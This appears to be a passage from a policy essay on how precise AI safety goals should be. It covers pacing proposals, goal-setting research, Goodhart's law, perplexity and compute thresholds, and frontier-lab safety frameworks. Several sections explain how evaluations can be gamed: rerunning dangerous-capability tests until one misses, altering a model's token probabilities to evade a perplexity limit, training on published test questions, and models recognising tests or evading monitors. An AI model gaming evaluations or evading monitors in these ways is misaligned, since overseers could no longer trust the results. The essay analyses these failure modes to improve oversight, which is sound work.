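These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, but they allow a comparison that nobody could have made in July. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety research "even an extra year or two". On Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would provide less than half a year, so most of the time Amodei hoped for would have to come from something else. Other parts of the law might provide some of it, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

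The details also revived the old disagreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause undesirable. Both positions are compatible with the July letter. New disputes arose too, such as whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that it mostly should not, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Still, Lifland likes the waiting period and mainly wants it to be longer. People who disagree about how long to wait are closer to a workable rule than people who disagree about whether to prepare at all, so the vague letter may well have been worth writing.

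### When nobody knows what works

Setting a precise target too early can make people worse at a task. In experiments that Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman published in 1989, air force trainees learned to direct simulated air traffic. Getting a target score while they were still learning the rules tended to hurt their performance, probably because thinking about the target took attention away from the task.

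Winters and Latham (1996) asked students to draw up class timetables. When the task was simple, students did best with a target for the number of timetables. When it was complex, students with a target did worse than those told to do their best, and those asked to discover a certain number of shortcuts did best of all. This last kind of goal is a learning goal, which specifies what people should find out instead of what result they should achieve. Seijts and colleagues (2004) found something similar with a business game about a mobile phone company. Players whose goal was to find a set number of strategies won a larger market share than players whose goal was a particular market share.

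Latham and colleagues (2008) conclude that people who have not yet developed effective routines should have a specific, difficult learning goal. The experiments support leaving the final result open for a while, provided that people know exactly what they have to learn in the meantime. They don't support vague goals, because "find six shortcuts" is as precise as "produce six timetables".

AI safety seems to fit the description. Britain's AI Security Institute knows of no way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, so a target such as "solve this by 2028" would give researchers little guidance and might lead them to settle for the first method that looked adequate. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* to develop tools is a kind of learning goal, but not a specific one. A better goal might be for researchers, by July 2027, to test three ways of checking whether a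 foreign data centre is training a frontier model and publish how often each fails.

A learning goal is useful only if people have something to learn from. Amodei thinks this is why a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

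Failure in these experiments was also harmless, because a student's bad timetable or bankrupt imaginary company hurts nobody. AI developers, by contrast, are making their models more powerful while still learning to control them. A chemist looking for an antidote can't describe it in advance, but she can keep the poison locked up until she finds it. Not knowing how to make a model safe is a good reason to leave the method open, but it doesn't justify being vague about what a developer may build or release before finding one.

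### When experts know what to do

The argument from expertise assumes that someone knows how to reach the goal. A hospital can ask a surgeon to remove an appendix safely without giving more detail, because she knows how and other surgeons would mean much the same by "safely". If nobody knows how to reach a goal, there are no such experts to rely on, so the arguments from ignorance and expertise can't both justify leaving the same goal vague.

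Each may apply to a different part of AI safety. An experienced security team probably needs only a general instruction to keep ordinary intruders out of a company's network. People who study how to control systems more capable than themselves have no comparable experience, and they disagree about basic matters. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. Told to take "adequate time", the two would do very different things.

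### No uniquely correct version

Some vague aims have no single correct precise version. Thoma (2026) makes this point about welfare economics in *The precision fallacy*. Someone looking for a flat may want more space and a shorter commute without having decided how many extra square metres would make up for ten more minutes on the train. Some economists try to work out what she would prefer if her choices were perfectly consistent, and treat that as her true interest. Thoma accepts that the flat-hunter ought to make her preferences precise, but the theory of rational choice and her own wishes may both leave open how she should do so. Until she decides how, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her.

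The pacing letter likewise gives no reason to prefer a wait of 60 days to one of 75, although a wait of ten minutes clearly wouldn't count as pacing. Anyone who proposes 60 days is making a decision and can't claim to have discovered what 1,386 people meant. So the figure needs its own defence, and it matters who chooses it.

But this doesn't mean the aim should stay vague. A town may have no uniquely correct speed limit between 28 and 32 miles an hour, but it still has to choose a specific limit.

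Vagueness can also lead people, through a series of small changes, to an outcome they would never have chosen. In Thoma's example, replacing one ornate golden door handle can't make a tacky flat tasteful, yet a long series of such changes can. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If a company improves its models a little every week, no single improvement may look significant and the wait may never begin, even though the models are far more capable by the end of the year. Lifland calls his own estimates generous because they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. One solution would be to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up.

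### Agreeing only on a word

A vague goal can also make people think they agree when they do not. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this the illusion of consensus. Many researchers and companies say they want to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Some mean a machine with human-level intelligence, while OpenAI has defined it as one that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Those who want to understand the mind and those who want to automate offices can both say they are working towards AGI, and so may never discuss whether they should be doing either. Researchers can also choose a definition after they have a result, which makes it hard to show that the result is not progress towards AGI.

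Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing AGI with several specific goals, but if the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI. They also accept that a contested word like "privacy" can be useful, because continued argument about its meaning lets it adapt to new technology. They mainly object to disagreement that people don't notice. The pacing letter avoids this better than talk of AGI does, because its website publishes signatories' comments alongside the statement. Someone reading only the statement could still be misled, as Soares fears.

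Even experts who work on the same problem every day can interpret a goal differently. Elvebakk and Steiro (2009) studied how politicians, road administrators, police and campaigners understood Norway's version of Vision Zero. Some focused on its ethics and others on particular safety measures. There was little public debate about the policy, so they were fairly free to form their own interpretations instead of a shared one. Langeland, who also studied the policy, found that keeping it abstract let everyone avoid conflicts with other goals until somebody had to act on it. Public agencies then had to settle those conflicts without clear instructions from politicians, and could settle them differently.

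This is a serious problem for the political argument, which assumes that people who agree on a vague goal will settle the details later. In Norway, unelected officials ended up making those decisions. The same could happen with an international agreement on AI if governments adopted a vague goal and left companies to interpret it.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025, was vague in a different way. It set a precise deadline, the end of 2026, for governments to agree on what AI must never do or be used for, but left them to decide where the lines should be.

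The idea has gained support since then. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called in September for common safety limits and independent verification. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body.

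None of this is the agreement the campaigners wanted. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the United Nations secretary-general was still urging countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and gave them another year. With less than four weeks left, governments are almost certain to miss the original deadline.

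More precise wording might not have helped, because a government that opposes any global control of AI won't change its mind when the lines are drafted more carefully. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China is suspicious of the American proposals for pacing, which it calls a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

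The deadline will at least make the failure obvious. But the call addressed governments in general, so no particular government will have broken a promise. Each can truthfully say that it could not have reached an international agreement alone.

### Which gaps do the most harm

The goals discussed here leave different things open.

| Goal | Which direction? | How far? | By when? | Who must act? |
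|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Develop tools for pacing AI | Not stated | Not stated | The United States government, with other countries |
| Amodei's waiting period | Delay the use of new models to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | When a law takes effect | Frontier developers, under a government agency |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Agree on prohibitions | Governments decide | End of 2026 | Governments in general |

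People can usually start work on a goal that lacks only an amount or a date. If the United States government funded one good method for checking what a data centre is doing, it would be closer to what the employees asked for, however many methods are eventually needed. It could also set a date later. Such vagueness does serious harm mainly when the missing amount determines whether a rule applies, as with "significantly greater" in the waiting period.

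A goal without a clear direction is worse, because people can sincerely pursue it and undo one another's work. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), an intergovernmental statement published by Government.nl, begins by reaffirming a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". One government could cite this sentence to justify keeping a dangerous model from the public, and another could cite it to justify giving the model to everyone. To make the sentence more precise, they would have to decide what to do when safety and availability conflict, which the current wording lets them avoid.

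Even people who want AI to slow down disagree about who must act. The employees addressed the United States government. In September, state lawmakers instead asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race.

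Until people settle who is responsible, each party can wait for another to begin. Leaving responsibility unassigned also makes the other gaps harder to fill, because filling them is nobody's job. Amodei's proposal does not define "significantly greater", but it includes an agency that could lengthen the waiting period, and a legislature could have that agency define the term too. The Paris Declaration says that "we all have a role" in protecting our societies, which assigns nobody in particular to decide what its words require.

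## The case against relying on precise targets

People who make a vague goal precise usually choose something to count. Nobody can count safety directly, so a regulator might count blocked requests, test scores or arithmetic operations, and ask developers to keep the number above or below some level. Critics of precise targets object that the number can fail to reflect how safe a system is, and that this is more likely once people have a reason to care about the number.

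In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned in a discussion of British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. Growth in the money supply had seemed a good guide to inflation, so governments hoped to control inflation by controlling the money supply. But if a government restricts one kind of lending, for example, banks and their customers can switch to another kind that the statistics leave out. "Goodhart's law" now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

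Goal displacement is a related mistake, in which people treat a measurable sub-goal as if it were the goal it was meant to serve. A teacher whose school demands high marks may drill her pupils on old exam papers while knowing that they are learning little. But a head teacher who sees the marks and thinks the pupils are well educated has displaced the goal.

Edvardsson Björnberg gives a reason this mistake is easy to make. People often don't understand a broad goal until someone has specified it through sub-goals, so the sub-goals partly determine what they take the goal to mean. A team that spends three years keeping models below a certain test score may come to think that "safe" means scoring below it.

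### Sub-goals that leave something out

Edvardsson Björnberg gives the example of a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It adopts the sub-goal of solving a higher percentage of sex crimes and, to achieve that, the further sub-goal of removing from its list any sex crime it hasn't solved within three weeks. Suppose it has solved 30 of the 100 cases on its list. If it removes 40 unsolved cases, its success rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent (30 out of 60), even though it hasn't solved any more crimes.

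Each sub-goal in this example is more specific than the one above it, so specificity alone can't make a set of sub-goals good. Edvardsson Björnberg proposes five tests for a good set. The table shows invented sub-goals that fail these tests, for the broad goal of keeping AI under human control.

| Test | What it requires | A sub-goal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The sub-goal tells people something that the broad goal did not. | Avoid losing control of AI. |
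| Relevance | Achieving the sub-goal helps to achieve the broad goal. | Close any incident report that nobody has explained within three weeks. |
| Consistency | People can pursue all the sub-goals together. | Keep full records of what AI agents do, and delete all records every night for privacy. |
| Comprehensiveness | The sub-goals cover the most important parts of the broad goal. | Test every model before releasing it, but not models that only the developer's own staff use. |
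| Non-redundancy | No two sub-goals cover the same part. | Report serious incidents within a week, and report major failures within seven days. |

The police department fails the test of relevance. Comprehensiveness is harder to achieve, and Edvardsson Björnberg says goal-setters seldom achieve it fully. Sweden's environmental goal of "a good built environment" had sub-goals for noise, gravel extraction, waste, cultural heritage and indoor air, but none for security or accessibility, which most people would also want from a town. People can keep track of only so many sub-goals, so adding one for everything would not solve the problem.

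Leaving something out of a target does the most harm when people can improve what is measured at the expense of the rest. A noise target would have left Swedish towns no worse off if they had merely ignored security, but if they had cut noise by closing busy streets at night, the remaining pedestrians might have been in more danger.

### Hitting the target by other means

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied what happened when the English health service attached serious consequences to its targets. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated hospital trusts from zero to three stars, based largely on whether they met targets, such as those for waiting times. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs.

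The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in early 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of letting them in. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and about a third of the services "corrected" some longer response times to less than eight minutes. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

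In the worst case, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments without reporting false figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood also describe managers gaming targets by holding back. If the government bases next year's target on this year's results, a manager who does very well this year will face a harder target next year. AI developers could face the same incentive. If a regulator requires the level of protection that the best company has already demonstrated, that company has less reason to demonstrate a better one.

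The health service is only a partial guide to AI, because the government imposed targets on it and punished failure to meet them, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own. A company that writes its own target has less need to game it, since it can choose an easy one. The two cases will become more alike if governments turn companies' frameworks into law.

### Good scores are partly good luck

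A measure can also mislead when everyone is honest. Suppose that an agency scores AI models for safety, and that each score S is the model's true safety T plus an error E that is independent of T and zero on average. If both T and E follow bell curves, and the agency measures S and T from their averages, the best estimate of a model's true safety is

T = S × Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies between models. If the errors vary as much as true safety does, the fraction is one half. A model that scores 3 units above average is then probably only 1.5 units above average in true safety. The rest of its score is luck.

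So if the agency wants models that are truly 3 units above average, it should require a score of 6. If the variance of the errors is three times that of true safety, it should require 12. If the law required a score of only 3, the agency would approve many models that are less safe than it intended, even if no one cheated.

The highest-scoring model is still the best choice if the agency has to choose one, because a higher score means higher expected safety. But people may overestimate how safe it is. The same applies inside a company that tries fifty versions of a safeguard and keeps the one that blocks the largest number of dangerous requests. Engineers should expect that version to do somewhat worse on requests that weren't in the test.

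### Reasons not to look

A target can also discourage people from finding out the truth. Holden Karnofsky admitted to feeling this pressure under Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic itself had to announce that a model had passed a threshold, which triggered a penalty for the company, whereas hospitals had their star ratings published by someone else.

A company can avoid such an announcement without lying. It decides when to test a model, how hard its testers should try to bring out a dangerous ability, and what to conclude from an unclear result. Suppose a test detects a certain ability 80 per cent of the time in models that have it, so a single run has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. The company could run the test three times, blame any alarm on a technical fault, and rely on the most reassuring result. If the runs are independent, this raises the chance of a miss to 1 − 0.8³, or about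 49 per cent, though each decision to run the test again might look like ordinary scientific caution.

One remedy is to require the safeguard unless the company can show that the model doesn't need it. A company then can't avoid the safeguard by not testing the model. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it switched on its Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. But Anthropic could afford those safeguards. If the default were a pause of several years, managers would be under great pressure to accept any test that let them avoid it, so somebody outside the company would have to choose the tests.

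A threshold that makes people less willing to look for danger is what philosophers call a self-defeating goal. Sven Ove Hansson, Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and John Cantwell (2016) distinguish three ways a goal can be self-defeating.

Sometimes having a goal gets in the way of achieving it. Someone who lies in bed determined to fall asleep will probably stay awake, and a company that has promised to pause if it finds dangerous abilities may become worse at finding them.

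In other cases, the process of setting the goal causes the problem. If a council spends a year debating which trees to protect, landowners can cut them down in the meantime. Similarly, a long negotiation over a limit on training AI models gives companies a reason to finish their largest training runs before the limit takes effect.

Finally, disclosing a goal can make it harder to achieve. A collector who tells the dealer she must have a certain vase will pay more for it. If a regulator publishes the exact questions in a safety test, a developer can train its model to answer them without fixing the underlying problem. But secrecy conflicts with accountability, since outsiders can hold a company only to goals they know about. Examiners deal with this conflict by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret, which would work for many AI tests too.

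### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies use a single number, called perplexity, to help decide how capable their systems may become. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November, argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

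Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage, one word at a time, and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N,

perplexity = [1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)]^(1/N).

If a model gave the three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

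Perplexity also measures how far a model can compress text. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, a word with a probability of 1/4 takes two and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The passage takes six bits, an average of two per word, so its perplexity is again 2², or 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

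Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, and that the other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

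Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has advantages over most tests. Models eventually get nearly full marks on most tests, which then can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, but they can always get a little better at predicting text. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, calls perplexity a natural metric on which to base limits.

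The proposal is much less precise than the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal until somebody chooses a number, but it is too harsh about the idea, because a limit that companies can raise only by proving something still constrains them until they prove it.

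Choosing a precise target is hard because nobody knows in advance how a given perplexity relates to safety. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. An agency that set the limit at 0.7 would be guessing how dangerous models above and below it are.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers teach a model to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good answers. Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare the loss of several OpenAI models with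 their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

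According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious problem because a safety limit needs an upper bound. A bridge engineer who wants to keep out lorries over ten tonnes gets little help from an instrument that shows only that a lorry weighs *at least* six.

A limit on pretraining that leaves out reinforcement learning could also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may produce less safe models. Bristol Eye Hospital similarly shifted its effort to the appointments that counted towards its target.

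Companies could also game the measure by making their models look worse at prediction, since the limit would forbid low perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

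An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a subtler change could have a large effect. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a company altered a model so that it gave one token in a hundred a probability 22,000 times too low, the change would add about 0.1 to the model's log-perplexity, using natural logarithms. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08, though OpenAI may use different units.

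Even honest companies may get figures that nobody can compare. Mowshowitz points out that the score depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. In the three-word example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another developer's model gave the passage the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, even though both models predict the passage equally well. This problem is fairly easy to solve. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could test every company on the same texts, and it could count letters instead of tokens.

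They worry more about what would happen after the limit ended. While it was in force, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Suppose that each month's discoveries would lower loss by 0.01, and that the limit holds loss at 0.76 for six months. When the limit ends, a company could go straight to 0.70. Safety researchers would have had six more months to prepare, but they would then face one large jump instead of six small steps, and a thief might have stolen the discoveries in the meantime.

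Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal if a reasonable third party supervises it. They argue that most ways of slowing AI leave a backlog of this kind, and that the extra time is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. They also consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and think companies could improve the limit as they found its faults. But they suspect that reinforcement learning could turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. Those models could then build still more capable systems despite the limit, so it might fail when people need it most.

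The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan supports sharing the data. According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit on loss with three checks: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI researchers' work. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. Both men work for companies that would have to obey whatever limit the industry adopted, so their preferences deserve careful examination, but this doesn't affect the figures in the table.

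Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Tests of whether models can evade monitors measure this much more directly than perplexity does. Perplexity would be more useful as a trigger than as a limit. A low loss means that a model is at least fairly capable, so a company that reached a new low could be required to stop and run those tests before training further. Some capable models have a higher loss, but that would matter less for a trigger than for a limit, as long as other triggers applied to those models.

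### Training computation and forbidden traits

Legal thresholds for training computation have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume developers will make models more capable by pretraining larger ones, but companies have been turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that developers now rely heavily on methods that the legal definitions often leave out, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and 10²⁴ to train a small one on its output, a threshold of 10²⁶ covers only the large model, even if the small one has learned a dangerous skill from it.

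Better training methods also make a fixed threshold weaker every year. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The American reporting threshold would not have covered them even if the government had not revoked it.

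The European threshold of 10²⁵ has held up better, partly because it is lower and partly because of how the law uses it. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. A developer can also argue that a model above it poses no such risk. Regulators use the threshold only to decide which models receive extra attention first, so an error in it does less harm.

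Another approach is to list the abilities or features that nobody may build into an AI system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Prohibiting precursors makes sense if it would be too dangerous to wait until superintelligence exists, just as a government may prohibit the ingredients of a bomb as well as the bomb.

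But each item on such a list is a proxy for danger, so it can cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems that already exist. The bill's supporters may intend this, since they also want to pause advanced development. Covering existing systems would be a mistake only if a listed trait were common in harmless ones. A new kind of system might also be just as dangerous without having any listed trait, and a company would have good reason to look for one. Legislators could reduce both errors by letting an agency amend the list, although companies would then lobby the agency.

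### More measures, not vaguer goals

These failures are reasons to distrust a single figure, but none of them shows that people would do better with a vague goal. English hospitals might have treated their patients worse if the government had asked them only to be prompt, and fewer people would have known about it. The target at Bristol Eye Hospital left out follow-up appointments, and a separate record, the hospital's incident reports, exposed the omission by showing how many patients had lost their sight.

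Using several measures helps against honest error as well as gaming. In the earlier example, a score of 3 implied true safety of only 1.5. If the agency averages *n* tests whose errors are independent and equally large, it should estimate true safety by multiplying the average score by *n*/(*n* + 1). An average of 3 then implies true safety of 2 with two tests and 2.4 with four. But if the tests all share the same error, perhaps because the model recognises them all as tests, adding more doesn't help.

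Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more promising than any single figure in it. It proposes to measure how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A company could satisfy a perplexity limit by holding back pretraining and using the computing power for reinforcement learning instead, but measuring how it divides that power might expose the change. Still, the measures can conflict. If safety research counts as AI research, a company that gives more safety work to AI will look worse on the first measure, even when the work makes its models safer.

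More measures also mean more false alarms. If a model must pass five independent tests, and each wrongly fails a safe model 10 per cent of the time, a safe model has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one. A company could average the scores instead, but then a model that easily evades its monitors might pass because it did well on everything else. A better rule would be to make the most important tests compulsory and use the others to decide where to look more closely.

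The measures also have to be revisable, because developers will learn how to satisfy them and new training methods will make some obsolete. A company might replace a measure merely because it had become inconvenient, so somebody else should make the changes and publish the old and new measures side by side for a while to let outsiders see what difference each change makes.

A broad standard can usefully supplement precise targets. A driver can drive dangerously in fog while obeying the speed limit, so many countries also have a general offence of dangerous driving. AI law could similarly provide that passing the required tests is no defence for a developer that knew its model was dangerous. Courts would find this duty harder to enforce than a numerical limit, as they do with dangerous driving, so numerical limits would still be needed.

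## Do current thresholds say enough to act on?

Advocates of precise thresholds and defenders of vague goals disagree about how precise a goal must be for people to act on it. Current thresholds are a test case. A threshold is too vague to guide action if two careful people can read it, accept the same facts and still do different things.

### Six texts and what they require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for several dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given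 only a broad aim. OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The 2025 version of the framework also called for halting development of Critical models until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall abilities, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Double the rate means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9). Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to carry out its programme of security research, logging, behavioural tests and public reports.

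Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a similar threshold, which a model reaches when it has led to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The framework doesn't give a figure for this acceleration. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger security and a review of its safety case before deployment, including large deployments inside the company.

xAI's August 2025 framework used numerical benchmarks. To be fit for deployment, a model had to lie less than "1 out of 2" times on MASK, a public test that pressures models to say things they believe to be false.

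California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing this risk, and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It doesn't forbid developers from taking the risk.

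The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to setting a limit. Developers that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". They define "acceptable" themselves, by setting measurable levels of each risk and leaving a safety margin.

The table judges each text as a whole conditional goal, including the response as well as the trigger.

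| Text | Which direction? | How far? | By when? | Who must act? | Evaluability | Approachability | Motivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical hacking | Clear: more protection | Partly clear: "sufficiently" has no measure | Clear: before deployment | Clear: OpenAI | Medium: experts can test hacking, but "many" has no number | High: OpenAI can add controls one by one, or wait | High: OpenAI can't sell the model until it acts |
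| Anthropic, automated research | Clear: more security and openness | Partly clear: the trigger has a number, but most of the response does not | Unclear: most measures have no deadline | Clear: the policy names the posts | Medium: outsiders can check the reports but not the baseline | High: Anthropic can do the work alone | Medium: failure would be public but need not stop a launch |
| Google DeepMind, faster research | Clear: more security and review | Unclear: "substantially" has no number | Clear: before deployment | Clear: Google DeepMind | Low: no stated rate to compare with | High: it can improve security, or wait | Medium: the review can hold up a launch, but the company runs it |
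| xAI, lying | Clear: fewer lies | Clear: under half | Clear: before deployment | Clear: xAI | High: anyone can run the test on a released model | High: training can reduce lying by degrees | Low: the standard asks for little effort |
| SB 53 | Partly clear: manage the risk, but not necessarily reduce it | Partly clear: it counts deaths but sets no probability | Clear for incident reports | Clear: large developers | Medium: officials can check the plan more easily than the risk | High: any developer can write and follow a plan | Medium: fines are small for large companies, but bad publicity may not be |
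| EU Code | Clear: keep risk acceptable | Unclear: each developer defines "acceptable" | Clear: before going ahead | Clear: each signatory | Medium: the levels must be measurable, but acceptability isn't | High: a developer can add safeguards, or wait | High: fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of turnover |

All six texts make an organisation responsible, and five clearly state the direction it should move in. Most don't adequately specify how far it must go. The exception is xAI's threshold, which is the most precise of the company goals and probably the least demanding, since a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass.

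### The "if" and the "then"

Company thresholds usually describe the dangerous ability in more detail than the safeguard. One example is Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which the company rewrote in May 2026. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and the help of people with recent doctorates from leading universities, "a small number" means hundreds, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Experts could still disagree about whether a particular model reaches the threshold, but the criteria are clear.

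The matching recommendation to industry is that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm. Nothing comparable to the footnotes explains how strong the argument must be or how large an increase in likelihood counts as significant.

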